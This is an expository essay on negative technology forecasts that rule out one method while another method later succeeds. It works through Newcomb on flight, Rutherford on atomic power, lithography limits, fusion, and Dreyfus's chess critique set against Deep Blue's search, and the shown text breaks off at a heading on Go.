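# Capability forecasts that rule out one method while another method succeeds

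## What is the difference between ruling out a method and ruling out a capability?

A capability forecast is a prediction about what a technology will be able to do by some date. Many of the best-known ones are negative. A critic finds a sound reason why the leading method cannot work, and concludes that the capability is impossible or at least far off. Critics have reasoned like this about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, and about other technologies for much longer. In several well-documented cases they were right about the method but wrong about the capability, because engineers achieved it another way. In other cases nobody found another way, and the forecast held up. Telling these cases apart in advance is hard, and the first step is to distinguish the method from the capability.

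A capability is what a system can do. A forecaster describes it by stating the inputs, the results and the conditions under which the system works, but not how it works. "Given a page of German, produce within a minute an English version that a bilingual reader accepts" describes a capability. A method is one way of achieving it, such as writing out a dictionary and grammar rules by hand, or training a program on millions of sentences that people have translated. Forecasters need to specify the conditions carefully, because unstated differences in them cause a lot of disagreement. Translating with one error a page is a different capability from translating with one error a book, and a method that achieves the first may be hopeless for the second.

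*Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), makes the same separation in defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them, the first of which is to focus on capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues argue that this focus helps show what AGI does not require, including consciousness and human-like thinking or understanding, though they consider those topics interesting for research. They also discuss the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's text from a person's. Whether a machine can think seems to them a separate question from what it can do, which is easier to measure and matters more for judging its impacts. A footnote allows that better tools for inspecting the inside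 of a network may one day make process-based measures practical, and that future definitions might use them.

The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates this principle, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, apply it to a list of ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning. They describe each faculty by what a system accomplishes, to stay neutral about the mechanism. The neutrality is incomplete because the list comes from research on human minds, and Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition will likely turn out to be irrelevant to machines. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues instead that definitions based on performance omit the architecture that makes intelligence genuine, and so give engineers no direction.

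That complaint has some force against a research plan, but forecasting is a different job. If a forecaster defines the goal to include the method, any argument against the method is automatically an argument against the goal. The forecaster has then used a definition to answer a question that only events can settle.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose someone in 1800 argues that no horse can run at 100 km/h, and that therefore nobody will ever travel at 100 km/h. The premise is true. The fastest racehorses manage about 70 km/h, and lighter riders and smoother tracks will not close a gap of that size. But the argument slides between claims of very different strength:

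- **This method cannot do it.** No horse can carry a rider at 100 km/h. The obstacle is a method-specific limit. It lies in muscle, bone and breath, and has no bearing on a vehicle without legs.
- **No known method can do it.** Someone in 1800 might have gone through coaches, sledges and sailing ships as well, and found nothing that would carry a passenger at that speed on request. This is a claim about a list, and it carries a date.
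- **No method can do it.** This needs a capability-wide limit, a reason that also covers machines nobody has thought of yet.

Some limits rule out a capability no matter what method is used. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which sorts AI predictions into four types, treats impossibility results as predictions too, because they constrain what anyone should expect to see. Its example is the conservation of energy, which implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. The law rules out every present and future design, so nobody has to inspect the parts of a new one.

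The claims also fail in different ways. "No known method can do it" stops being true once someone invents a method that works, while a single counterexample disproves "no method can do it", even if the counterexample has no practical use. For example, a person who falls 50 metres exceeds 100 km/h, so no law of nature forbids that speed. But a traveller needs to survive the trip, so the fall doesn't help solve the engineering problem.

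*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the strongest claim about AI, that machines cannot match the general intelligence of human beings. It responds to two objections. The first is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. The paper replies that this establishes nothing. Even if that reply is wrong, the objection would show only that a suitable program exists, not that anybody will find it or could afford to run it. The second objection is that AI systems keep scoring higher on standard tests, and the paper replies that recent audits seriously undermine those tests. If the audits are right, there is less evidence of progress, but faults in a test don't show that every possible method must fail. An impossibility claim needs a separate argument for that.

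An impossibility proof can be sound without ruling out the capability people care about. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds based on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no problem-solving procedure beats all others across every possible problem. Edmonds showed that there is no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This leaves room for an algorithm that does better than any human in every situation a human would ever meet, even though it seems at first to rule out AI altogether. Such an algorithm would surely be enough for most purposes.

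### The premise that usually goes unstated

Written out in full, the argument from a failed method runs:

1. Method M cannot produce capability C.
2. M is the only method that will be available by date T.
3. Therefore nobody will have capability C by date T.

The logic is valid, but critics tend to argue at length for the first premise and then draw the conclusion without stating the only-method assumption that connects them. In the transport example, that assumption is that horses are the only means of fast travel there will ever be. Someone who had to state it explicitly would probably want to think about it first.

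Philosophers call an argument with this kind of gap, an unstated premise, an enthymeme. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for such gaps in any AI prediction, including assumptions the predictor was not aware of making. They apply this to the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a statement that a formal system can express but, if the system is consistent, cannot prove). They find that the argument relies on the unstated assumption that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an all-knowing logical system than like a person. That assumption may be true, but whether it is true is now the point in dispute, and this is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

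Stating a forecast's hidden premise usually weakens the forecast. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the forecast no longer applies to futures in which the premise is false, so uncertainty goes up, but what remains is more likely to be true. "Unless somebody finds a way to do without horses, nobody will travel at 100 km/h" is duller than the original, but it is correct, and it makes clear that the chance of somebody finding a way is what is worth estimating.

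The only-method assumption becomes less reliable as the forecast period gets longer. For a forecast about next year, "no known method can do it" is decent evidence, because new methods take time to build and the known ones are nearly all that will be available. It is much weaker evidence for a forecast about the next fifty years, and a forecast of "never" has to assume that no method anyone could invent would work.

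A famous real example in AI is "Alchemy and AI", an attack on the AI research of the day that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues call much of it astoundingly prescient, in particular its account of the trouble that ambiguity and context in human language would give computers. They fault Dreyfus for not foreseeing that AI researchers would develop new methods to overcome those problems. Dreyfus did allow for a different kind of machine, and advised thinking in the long run about "non-digital automata", but he left out the possibility of a different kind of program on the same digital computers.

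### The methods that AI critics argue about

In the oldest approach to AI, programmers write the rules of a task by hand. Search finds an answer by generating many candidate moves, plans or programs and comparing them. For example, a route planner can try thousands of combinations of roads and keep the shortest. Learning sets a system's behaviour by using data or experience to adjust the numbers inside it, called parameters, so nobody has to write the rules.

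The part of a modern AI system that learns is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, and a training program adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors on training examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

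A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, trained further for other tasks. Before answering, it can write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text. This text can serve as working memory because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for predicting the next piece of text. A reasoning model is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Long chains use more inference compute, which is the computation used when a model answers rather than during training.

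These methods can be combined. A program can learn which moves look promising and then search among them, and a reasoning model is at once a neural network, a language model and a product of reinforcement learning. Evaluators also run a model inside a harness, the software that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts. So a claim like "neural networks cannot do this" doesn't specify the network's size, its training or its inference compute. Readers may have taken it to cover all neural networks when the critic had one particular setup in mind.

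### Sorting the forecasts that failed

When a capability arrives after somebody has ruled it out, the case belongs in one of three groups:

- **(a) Substitution.** The criticised method stayed inadequate and a substitute method worked. Horses never reached 100 km/h and trains did.
- **(b) More resources.** The criticised method itself worked once it had more computing power, data, money or time. The counterpart in transport is a critic who watches an early locomotive crawl along at 20 km/h, declares that steam will never reach 100, and is refuted by a bigger boiler and better track.
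- **(c) Disputed modification.** A modified version of the method worked, and people disagree about whether it is still the same method.

The grouping matters because the critic's mistake is different in each case. In a substitution, the critic was right about the method and wrong only in assuming that no other method would work. The finding may even have helped engineers by showing them where not to spend their effort. Where the same method succeeded with more resources, the critic's finding was either wrong or true only of the equipment of the day and stated without that qualification. Anyone who treats every failed forecast as a substitution will be too kind to critics and will miss how often a method dismissed as unworkable just didn't work yet at that size.

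Disputed modifications are hard to classify, and they are common in AI because its methods are easy to combine. One way to judge them is to check whether the critic's reason still applies to the version that worked. For example, a critic might say that a language model cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers because it must produce the answer in one go, with no room for intermediate results. Developers then train the model to write out a chain of thought, and it multiplies correctly. The critic named a real obstacle and the developers removed it, so the case is close to a substitution. But if the critic had instead said that no system trained on text could ever do arithmetic, because text is only words, that reason would still apply to the modified model, and its correct answers would refute it. Two critics can therefore make the same failed forecast about the same system and deserve different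 verdicts because they gave different reasons. The record is often less clear than in this example, since many critics gave several reasons at once or none that anyone could check.

All three groups contain only capabilities that were eventually achieved. They leave out perpetual motion, as well as any capability that critics ruled out after considering only one method and that nobody has produced since. A count that omits such cases will make critics look wrong every time.

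## In other technologies, when did a second method appear and when did it not?

Older technologies are useful cases because many forecasts about them have had time to come true or fail, and some critics left calculations that readers can check. Engineers succeeded with flying machines, atomic power and the printing of computer chips despite the critics' calculations, but they have not succeeded with perpetual motion. Fusion power and nuclear-powered aircraft are more complicated failures.

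### Newcomb and the flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave a geometrical reason for doubting that a machine heavier than air would ever carry a person. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its volume, and so its weight, by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much weight.

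Suppose a toy flyer weighs 1 gram and its wings can lift 3 grams. At double size it weighs 8 grams and can lift 12, which leaves 4 grams for cargo. At triple size it weighs 27 grams and can lift 27, so it can carry no cargo, and any larger copy is too heavy to fly. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

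The geometry is right, and aircraft designers still use it, but it limits size only for copies of one design flying at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb himself wrote in a later essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), that a slightly tilted plane will bear any weight if it moves fast enough.

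Flying faster takes more power. If drag grows in proportion to weight, the doubled machine has eight times the drag and must overcome it at 1.4 times the speed, so it needs about 11 times the power from an engine that weighs eight times as much. So there is still a largest size, but it depends on how much power an engine gives per kilogram and how light a stiff wing can be, neither of which can be worked out from geometry alone.

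Newcomb said he would change his mind if there were a metal for wings that, in a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. Aluminium nearly meets the weight condition but isn't stiff enough, which matters only if the wing has to be a flat sheet. Wilbur and Orville Wright held two cloth-covered wooden wings apart with struts and wires, so that the pair worked like a bridge truss and got its stiffness from its depth. They also curved the wings, having measured the lift of many small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901. Their 1903 machine had about 47 square metres of wing and weighed roughly 340 kg with its pilot.

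The Wrights' petrol engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed around 80 kg. Newcomb discussed steam and electricity, although petrol engines had already flown by 1901. The engineer Octave Chanute, in a 1904 survey reproduced by Today in Science History, described how Alberto Santos-Dumont fitted one to an airship and won a prize in 1901 for flying three and a half miles each way. But a good engine wasn't enough. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had one with about four times the power of the Wrights', and his full-sized machine still fell into the Potomac River twice in the autumn of 1903.

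Newcomb's calculation did not address balance, which was a separate problem. Chanute had been working on it with piloted gliders. In *Chanute Experiments* he describes wanting a mechanism that would shift the wings automatically to restore balance, leaving the operator only to steer and land. The Wrights instead had the pilot maintain balance. He could twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and move a rudder and a forward elevator. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest covering 260 metres in 59 seconds.

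Newcomb limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout", and accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a designer could evade it by changing the model to what amounted to many small machines. But he drew a much broader conclusion, calling it as good as demonstrated that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. Today in Science History dates the essay's first appearance to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

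This claim that no known method would work was wrong, because spruce, muslin, wire and petrol engines, all familiar at the time, were enough for flight. Smaller-scale evidence also contradicted it. In 1896 an unpiloted steam-powered model of Langley's, weighing about 11 kg, had flown roughly a kilometre.

Newcomb's forecast was about flying "long distances", so the 260-metre flight did not contradict it. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he still did not share the public's belief in very great practical progress. By 1911 even the qualified forecast had failed, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* compared it with a flight across much of the United States.

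### Rutherford and atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power in a talk on 11 September 1933. His argument compared the energy put in with the energy released. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had been accelerating protons (hydrogen nuclei) and firing them at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two fast particles with a combined energy of about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). The proton might have needed only 250,000 electronvolts, so a hit released nearly 70 times the energy used to accelerate the proton.

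Hardly any protons hit a nucleus. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and most protons lose their energy to the target's electrons first. At 250,000 volts, something like one proton in a billion caused a reaction, so the experimenter put in about 15 million times as much energy as came out. Breaking even would have taken a reaction from about one proton in 70, and nobody had any prospect of improving the odds that much.

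*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces The Times's account of Rutherford's remarks. Rutherford granted that a single reaction could yield far more energy than the proton supplied, but said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He was right about that method. But he also said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", a claim that covers every method.

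An alternative had appeared the year before, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them and electrons do not slow them down. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of Rutherford's talk, predicts that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research", a few sentences before it dismisses hopes of atomic power as "the merest moonshine".

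Making neutrons also took energy, so neutrons alone would not have fixed the energy balance. The physicist Leo Szilard, newly arrived in London as a refugee, read about the talk in the newspapers. He later said that he was crossing a street when he realized that an element would fix the balance if a neutron could split it and it gave off two neutrons in the process. Each reaction would then supply the neutrons for the next ones, and no outside energy would be needed to make them.

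Physicists describe such a chain with a multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one reaction that go on to cause another. After n generations, a starting population of N neutrons has become N × kⁿ. Take 100 neutrons to start with:

- With k = 0.9, fewer than one is left after 50 generations, and the chain dies out.
- With k = 1, there are still 100, which is how a reactor runs at steady power.
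- With k = 1.1, there are about 11,700 after 50 generations and 1.4 million after 100.

If the number of neutrons doubles each generation (k = 2), a single neutron leads to about 10²⁴ after 80 generations, comparable to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. The energy spent on the first neutron then no longer matters. Rutherford's ratio of hits to shots was still correct for protons, but it was no longer relevant.

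In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He wrongly chose beryllium first because of an error in the published mass of helium. He thought £2,000 would pay for a systematic search through the elements, but he could not raise it. He filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he had no suitable element until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in January 1939 that neutrons split uranium. A uranium nucleus releases between two and three neutrons when it splits. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran a self-sustaining reactor on 2 December 1942.

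So for more than five years "nobody knows how to do this" was a fair description, though opinion was not unanimous. Science News ran the headline *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses* in April 1936 and *May Yet Tap Atom's Energy, Yale Scientist Declares* a year later.

Rutherford may not have believed his own forecast. Backreaction summarises an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately talked the idea down because he feared it would lead to a weapon. But a physicist interviewed for Web of Stories remembered Rutherford spending over twenty minutes of a lecture on how hard it is to bring nuclei close together, which suggests his objection was technical. Either way, his public argument was about charged particles, but his conclusion was not limited to them.

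### Lithography and the limit that kept moving

Optical lithography prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer lines make faster chips, and from 1977 onwards experts predicted that the process would soon reach its physical limit and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced those predictions using interviews with over a hundred people in the industry.

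The limit came from a standard formula in optics:

Smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens, the resist and the process. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167, and they doubted that wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometres would be usable. They therefore predicted a limit of 1.44 micrometres, which is 0.240 micrometres divided by 0.167.

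The aperture of 0.167 also came from a calculation. A wider lens has a shallower depth of focus, so a smaller error in the wafer's position blurs the image. This depth equals 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture², and chipmakers wanted it to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. If k₁ is 1, that requirement limits the aperture to 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167, at any wavelength. The optics were sound, but the factor of three came from the chipmakers' working habits.

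As Henderson shows, all the inputs except the wavelength then moved. The 0.167 aperture also reflected a type of machine that focused with mirrors, and machines with glass lenses came into use from 1978. Nikon and Canon made those lenses much larger than Western experts had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to keep their wafers in focus and accepted a ratio of 1 to 1, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and process control brought k₁ down. Putting the new values into the same formula gives:

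| Assumptions | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses, tighter focus | 240 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists, in production | 240 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Better resists, in research | 240 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

According to Henderson's paper, industry experts in 1994 put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 micrometres and expected leading-edge chipmakers to abandon it within three or four years. But *Limits of Lithography* (2001) stated that manufacturers had always printed integrated circuits optically. Engineers later used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture above 1, a value no lens can reach in air. These changes brought the smallest features to around 0.04 micrometres.

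This failure differs from Rutherford's because the forecasters expected a second method, X-ray lithography, to replace optical lithography, and the old one outlasted it. By 1994, X-ray machines designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres had to reach 0.1 micrometres to compete, and their masks were fragile and hard to make. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on them. This is mostly a case of the criticised method working after more development, but extreme ultraviolet lithography is harder to classify. Since about 2019, chipmakers have used it to print their finest layers, with 13.5-nanometre light and mirrors in a vacuum. Researchers once called it a kind of soft X-ray lithography, so whether optical lithography was ever replaced depends partly on which name people use for the newer method.

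### When no adequate substitute came

Perpetual motion is the clearest case of a capability-wide limit. A typical design is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, which is meant to keep that side heavier. But each weight returns to its starting height after a full turn, so gravity adds no net energy, whatever path the weight takes, and friction removes some. Changing the number of weights or the shape of the hinges doesn't affect this. Using magnets or floats instead doesn't help either, because conservation of energy applies to them too.

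The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, some seventy years before physicists stated the conservation of energy in general form. The decision was right, but it rested on mechanical arguments and a very long record of failures, which are weaker support than a general law. A forecaster in 1775 should therefore have been less sure that such machines were impossible than one in 1875.

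Newcomb thought flight might be impossible by any method. He compared it to three ancient geometry problems that mathematicians had proved insoluble, one of which was to divide any angle into three equal parts. That proof rules out only one method, construction with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Archimedes knew how to trisect an angle with a marked ruler.

Fusion power is a harder case. No physical law forbids it, since the Sun releases energy by fusing light nuclei. The method closest to Rutherford's experiments, firing nuclei at a cold target, fails for the reason he gave, which is that most of the energy goes into the target's electrons. Physicists therefore turned to heating a gas to over 100 million degrees, so that nuclei that miss one another keep their energy and can collide again. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, president of the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva,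 predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

Fusion researchers found several alternatives to their first method. They tried squeezing the hot gas with electric currents, trapping it between magnetic mirrors, and confining it in twisted magnetic rings. After good Soviet results in 1968, many groups switched to the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. Others compressed fuel pellets with lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Later shots have produced more, but still much less than the lasers draw. At the end of 2026, commercial fusion power is still only planned. Helion, an American company, has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, while ITER, the international tokamak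 under construction in France, is scheduled to start using its full-power fuel in 2039.

A substitute method can appear and still not be enough, as happened in fusion. Each new approach removed one obstacle and exposed another, such as turbulence that let heat escape or neutrons that damaged the walls. A commercial plant also has to meet a stricter standard than a physics experiment, because it must run reliably and compete on price with gas, wind and solar power.

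Whether a second method appeared for nuclear-powered aircraft depends on how one describes the capability. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a bomber that could stay up for days on reactor power. Engineers ran a jet engine on reactor heat on the ground in 1956, and a converted bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, though the reactor never powered the plane. The main difficulty was the many tons of shielding the crew needed. A crash could also spread radioactive material over the countryside.

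President Kennedy cancelled the programme, and no country has put a crewed nuclear-powered aircraft into service. The air force had wanted such an aircraft as a way to reach distant targets from home bases, and it achieved that by other methods. In January 1957 three B-52 bombers flew around the world without landing by refuelling in the air, and long-range missiles followed within a few years.

Supersonic airliners are a different case because they did enter service. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets, and its sonic boom kept it off most overland routes. Nobody has run a supersonic passenger service since. New designs shape the aircraft to soften the boom, and NASA's X-59, built to test this, first flew in October 2025. A 1970 prediction that supersonic travel would never become ordinary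 would have been right so far, even though Concorde worked.

### What a forecaster could have seen at the time

A forecaster in 1903 or 1933 could not know which technologies would succeed, but could have checked whether the critic's reason applied to other designs. Newcomb stated the restriction on his scaling law in his essay, and Rutherford's figures were plainly about charged particles. In lithography, the forecaster could have checked where the numbers came from. The formula came from physics, but the 0.167 and the 3 described the equipment and practices of 1977. The argument against the overbalanced wheel contains no such numbers that an inventor could improve.

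Whether a working example already existed was also informative. Nobody had ever seen a machine produce energy from nothing. But birds flew, people glided, and a model aircraft had flown a kilometre before Newcomb wrote, and radioactive elements had been releasing nuclear energy in laboratories for decades before Rutherford's talk.

These checks separate perpetual motion from the rest quite well, but they are much less useful for separating fission from fusion. In 1955 fusion had the Sun and the hydrogen bomb as working examples, several untried methods, and no physical law against it, so it looked at least as promising as Szilard's chain reaction had in 1933, when he had no suitable element. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded from these checks that both were possible, but not when either would be achieved.

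One difference visible early was how demanding the target was. The Wrights needed a minute in the air with one person on board, and Fermi's first reactor produced almost no useful power. Fusion and supersonic travel missed a commercial target, which also depends on competitors' prices. Newcomb's minor predictions look better given this difference. He expected that a flying machine, if one ever came, would carry only its owner and be no faster or cheaper than the train from Boston to New York, which was about right for the first years of aviation.

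### Why famous failures give no base rate

Cases like Newcomb's don't show that experts who say "impossible" are usually wrong, because failed forecasts are more likely to be repeated. People still quote Newcomb's forecast because aeroplanes exist. A professor who said in 1903 that nobody would cross the Atlantic by rocket in the next ten years would have been correct, but no one would have a reason to quote the forecast.

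Suppose experts make 1,000 negative forecasts and 50 turn out wrong. An anthologist picks 40 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones because the wrong ones make better stories. About 95% of the forecasts in the book are wrong, compared with 5% of all those the experts made. The anthologist could have compiled the same book if 500 of the 1,000 had been wrong, so readers can't infer the error rate from it. To estimate that rate, someone would have to collect forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every negative forecast in one journal over ten years, and then check the outcome of each one.

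People sometimes use the famous failed forecasts as evidence for capabilities that physics rules out. *Historical Perspective*, a retelling of the Newcomb story, appears on a website about Johann Bessler, who exhibited a supposed perpetual-motion wheel in the 1710s. Newcomb was wrong about the aeroplane, but he had anticipated this argument and was right to reject it. In 1901 he complained that people answered objections by saying "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and called this an unsound inference for a wonder long sought and never found.

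A fairer sample would still be biased towards the sceptics, because it would count unfinished cases as successes for them. A forecast of "never" fails when somebody builds the thing, but it can't be confirmed while people are still trying. A tally made in 1900 would have counted flight this way, one made in 1935 would have counted atomic power, and one made today would count fusion.

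## Why did chess and Go fall to methods the critics had discounted?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Many early researchers thought a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts. Some sceptics similarly assumed that champion play would need something like human judgement, and concluded that it was a long way off. Programs eventually reached champion level at chess without that judgement. The methods that had worked for chess failed at Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible moves, until programs learned something that serves the same purpose as that judgement.

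### Zeroing in and counting out

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works out what might follow if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But the player had "zeroed in" on the rook rather than checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus attributed this to a vague awareness of the whole board that made one area look promising.

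Simon and his colleagues had themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, compared this with MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had beaten him. In one tournament game, MacHack spent fifteen minutes considering 26,000 alternatives. Dreyfus conceded that it found an excellent move, but argued that humans find more brilliant ones after considering only 100 or 200, so they must be doing something other than counting through alternatives. He also argued against the possibility that they count unconsciously, because if that process were fast and accurate, players would have no reason to switch to slow conscious counting halfway through.

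Dreyfus extended this good argument about people to a forecast about programs by appealing to exponential growth. He argued that the number of continuations multiplies with every move, so a program has to discard most of them by rules of thumb, and any such rule will sometimes discard the winning line. Seymour Papert of MIT objected to this only-method assumption in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saying that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how one algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could.

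Douglas Hofstadter made the assumption more openly in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might decline a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter offered this as a personal opinion that he might revise. After a machine had beaten the world champion, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that the prediction had seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

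In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, made a more modest forecast when he bet that no chess program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, programs began to defeat some of the top players only in the late 1980s.

### How a chess program counts out

Suppose a program can make move A, B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. An evaluation function, which is a formula for scoring a position, gives the nine resulting positions these scores, where higher is better for the program:

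| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 8 | 2 |
| C | 6, 5, 7 | 5 |

The minimax rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. The program therefore picks the move with the best worst case, which is C. Move B could lead to a 9, but a competent opponent would not allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with fewer evaluations. Move A guarantees the program a score of at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program skips the other two replies, saving two of the nine evaluations. If it had started with C, which is worth 5, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each, for a total of five evaluations. The search therefore takes less work when the program examines good moves first.

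With b moves available at each turn, looking d turns ahead produces bᵈ final positions. Alpha-beta pruning with the best possible move ordering needs to examine only about 2 × b^(d/2) of them. A chess player has around 35 legal moves at each turn, so looking eight turns ahead (four by each side) means examining about 2.25 trillion positions without pruning and about 3 million with the best ordering.

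IBM's Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 480 special-purpose chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), but the chips could not divide the work perfectly. The usual figure for the whole machine is 200 million positions a second. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives that figure but also a count of 18 billion positions in three minutes, which is 100 million a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two positions a second.

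Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Even specialists had expected a win to take longer. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits telling an AI class after the first match that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans.

### Was Deep Blue a substitute method?

Dreyfus had considered the possibility of a machine like Deep Blue. In 1965 he asked whether programmers could get "the speed and accuracy of computers to bludgeon through" where people use more elegant techniques. He answered that only experiments could show how far "newer and faster machines" and better programs would go, though recent disappointments suggested that "the boundary may be near". For chess, he called the problem of discarded moves "only a practical objection", since a computer could in principle calculate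 the whole game. In 1972 he said again that it was "an empirical question" how far such programs could go.

So Dreyfus was predicting that counting out would soon reach its limits, not claiming to have proved it, and his prediction was wrong. Alpha-beta pruning dates from the 1950s, and the largest change after that was speed. MacHack examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, or about 29 a second, and even the lower figure for Deep Blue is over three million times that. Dreyfus's criticism still applied to Deep Blue, which had no vague awareness of the whole board and examined billions of positions for each move. By the test used earlier for disputed modifications, chess is mainly a case of the criticised method working with more resources. Armstrong and colleagues admire Dreyfus's wider critique, but chess is one of its weaker parts.

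Speed may deserve less of the credit. Seirawan, a grandmaster, attributed the result to brute calculation, but Simon and Munakata, writing in the same article, attributed most of the improvement since 1996 to chess knowledge. They estimated that pruning left Deep Blue with only four or five moves to follow at each turn, so doubling its speed would let it look at most half a turn further ahead. They thought this was too little to explain how much better it played. Simon had reason to favor this explanation, since he had long argued that good play depends on knowledge and selective search. But Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, also list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success, along with the chips, the parallel hardware and a search that followed some lines more deeply than others.

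Deep Blue's knowledge was still not the kind that Dreyfus had said programs lacked. In 1965 he argued that a program could never define "danger" properly. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger, so the definition would be circular. A deep search makes much of this definition unnecessary, because the program can play out the capture and count the pieces left. Once the exchanges are over, a rough score of the position is often good enough.

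People disagreed about how different Deep Blue's method was from human play. *Watson Still Can't Think* (2011) describes Deep Blue as following "something like this brute force strategy" that researchers had used to solve checkers, although Deep Blue estimated the value of most positions and did not solve chess. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the view that its methods were entirely unlike Kasparov's, arguing that a brain may also search and prune. Even if Dennett is right, Kasparov examined far fewer positions, so Dreyfus had noticed a real difference, though it didn't prevent the machine from winning.

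### Why the same search failed at Go

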